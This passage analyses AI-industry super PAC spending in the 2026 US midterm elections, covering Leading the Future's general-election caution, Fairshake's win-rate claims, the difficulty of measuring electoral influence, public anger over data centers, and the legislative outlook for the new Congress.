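There are some signs that the warning didn't work well. Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the strictest of the state laws, about two weeks after Bores lost, and six members of the House sponsored the FRONTIER Act a month later. But Illinois legislators had passed the bill before the primary, and OpenAI had endorsed it. A better test would be whether fewer legislators introduce bills that the whole industry opposes.

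### The general election

Leading the Future became much more cautious in the fall. According to Bot Mutiny, it had spent only $7.4 million on general election races by October 26, although the network reported $34 million in cash. Sledge calculated that just 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The network finished the year's campaigns with a little over $20 million unspent.

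Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to help the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, the group's largest spending on a competitive race. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," Stan reported. AI super PACs spent $79 million in total on 68 House and Senate seats in the primaries and the general election.

Democrats won large majorities in both chambers, including at least 259 of the 435 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported in the closest races lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but Republicans on its own side lost too. Almost any group that backed vulnerable Republicans would have done badly in such an election, whatever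 its position on AI.

### Why a win rate says little

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC, shows how a network can advertise a high win rate even after losing its most important races. After the election, a spokesman said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races (about 92 percent). *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to losing efforts.

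In *Election results*, White counts a general election race as competitive if forecasters rated it before the vote as a toss-up or as leaning toward one party. In any other race, helping the favorite adds a win to the network's record but probably doesn't change who goes to Congress.

The day after the election, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported that the two industries' super PACs had together lost nine of the 12 competitive races with a declared winner, spending $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Those figures reflect cryptocurrency much more than AI, because three of Fairshake's defeats, in Ohio, Michigan and Wisconsin, accounted for $58.6 million. The AI networks had entered so few close races that their results are weak evidence of whether their money can win one.

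The primary records in the table above are another reason for doubt. By early summer, both networks had won nearly every race they had tried to influence, except the one over Bores. One network wanted to override state laws and the other wanted to keep them, so they can't both have been moving Congress toward their own position. Many of their candidates would probably have won without their support.

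Even so, money in a safe race isn't necessarily wasted. A member who was certain to win may still be grateful for $500,000 in advertising, and will be in office when the donor wants a meeting. Supporting favorites in both parties also avoids making enemies. The cryptocurrency industry took that risk when it spent $64 million to keep the Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, where he is now joining a Democratic majority. Leading the Future wants a national law, which will probably need votes from both parties, so it had good reason to stay out of the races that would decide control of Congress.

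To measure influence, researchers would have to look at what members do after the election. They could check whether members who received a network's help are more likely to support overriding state AI laws than similar members who didn't. Even if they are, the money may not have changed their minds, because the network may have chosen them for views they already held. Members' records from before the donation would help distinguish these explanations. Nobody can do this for the 2026 spending yet because the new Congress hasn't met.

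### Anger about data centers

Some observers think the AI networks held back because the public had turned against the industry. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Leading the Future had the money to spend more. But its caution in the fall could also reflect a strategy of staying friendly with both parties and the poor prospects of Republicans in close races.

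The strongest evidence of public anger comes from local ballots. Stan reported that voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the day of the midterms. These votes are more informative than the congressional races because they didn't involve a candidate's party or personality. But they don't represent the whole country, since such measures are most likely to reach the ballot where people already object to a project. In a March Pew Research Center survey, only about a third of Americans thought data centers did more harm than good to the environment, energy costs and local quality of life, according to Fortune (2026).

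Lau and colleagues noted an NBC exit poll which found that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on the choice of more than half of voters. The question combined two subjects that matter differently for safety rules. A voter angry about electricity bills may want the county to refuse a data center permit, but the company can then build elsewhere and train the same model. A voter who fears that AI will escape human control would want somebody to test the model wherever the computers are.

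Safety advocates may still benefit from the anger because it makes the industry's money less frightening. An opponent can use a donation against the candidate who receives it, as Andrews did in South Carolina. But the anger could also cause trouble among the advocates' allies, since construction unions want the jobs that data centers bring, and a legislator who has promised to stop a local project may have no opinion about audits.

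Democrats also gained six governorships in the election, for a total of 30, and won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Lau and colleagues expected that states might move faster than Congress, and reported that many winners had promised to deal with data centers and digital surveillance. In Washington, the result may have encouraged Trahan to leave stricter state laws in force in her revised FRONTIER Act, though she had been under pressure to change that section since the summer.

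House Democrats have not decided who will write AI legislation. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against the idea to protect their authority. Whoever writes the legislation will face many more AI lobbyists than the last Congress did when it began, and a super PAC network that has already saved $20 million for its next campaign.
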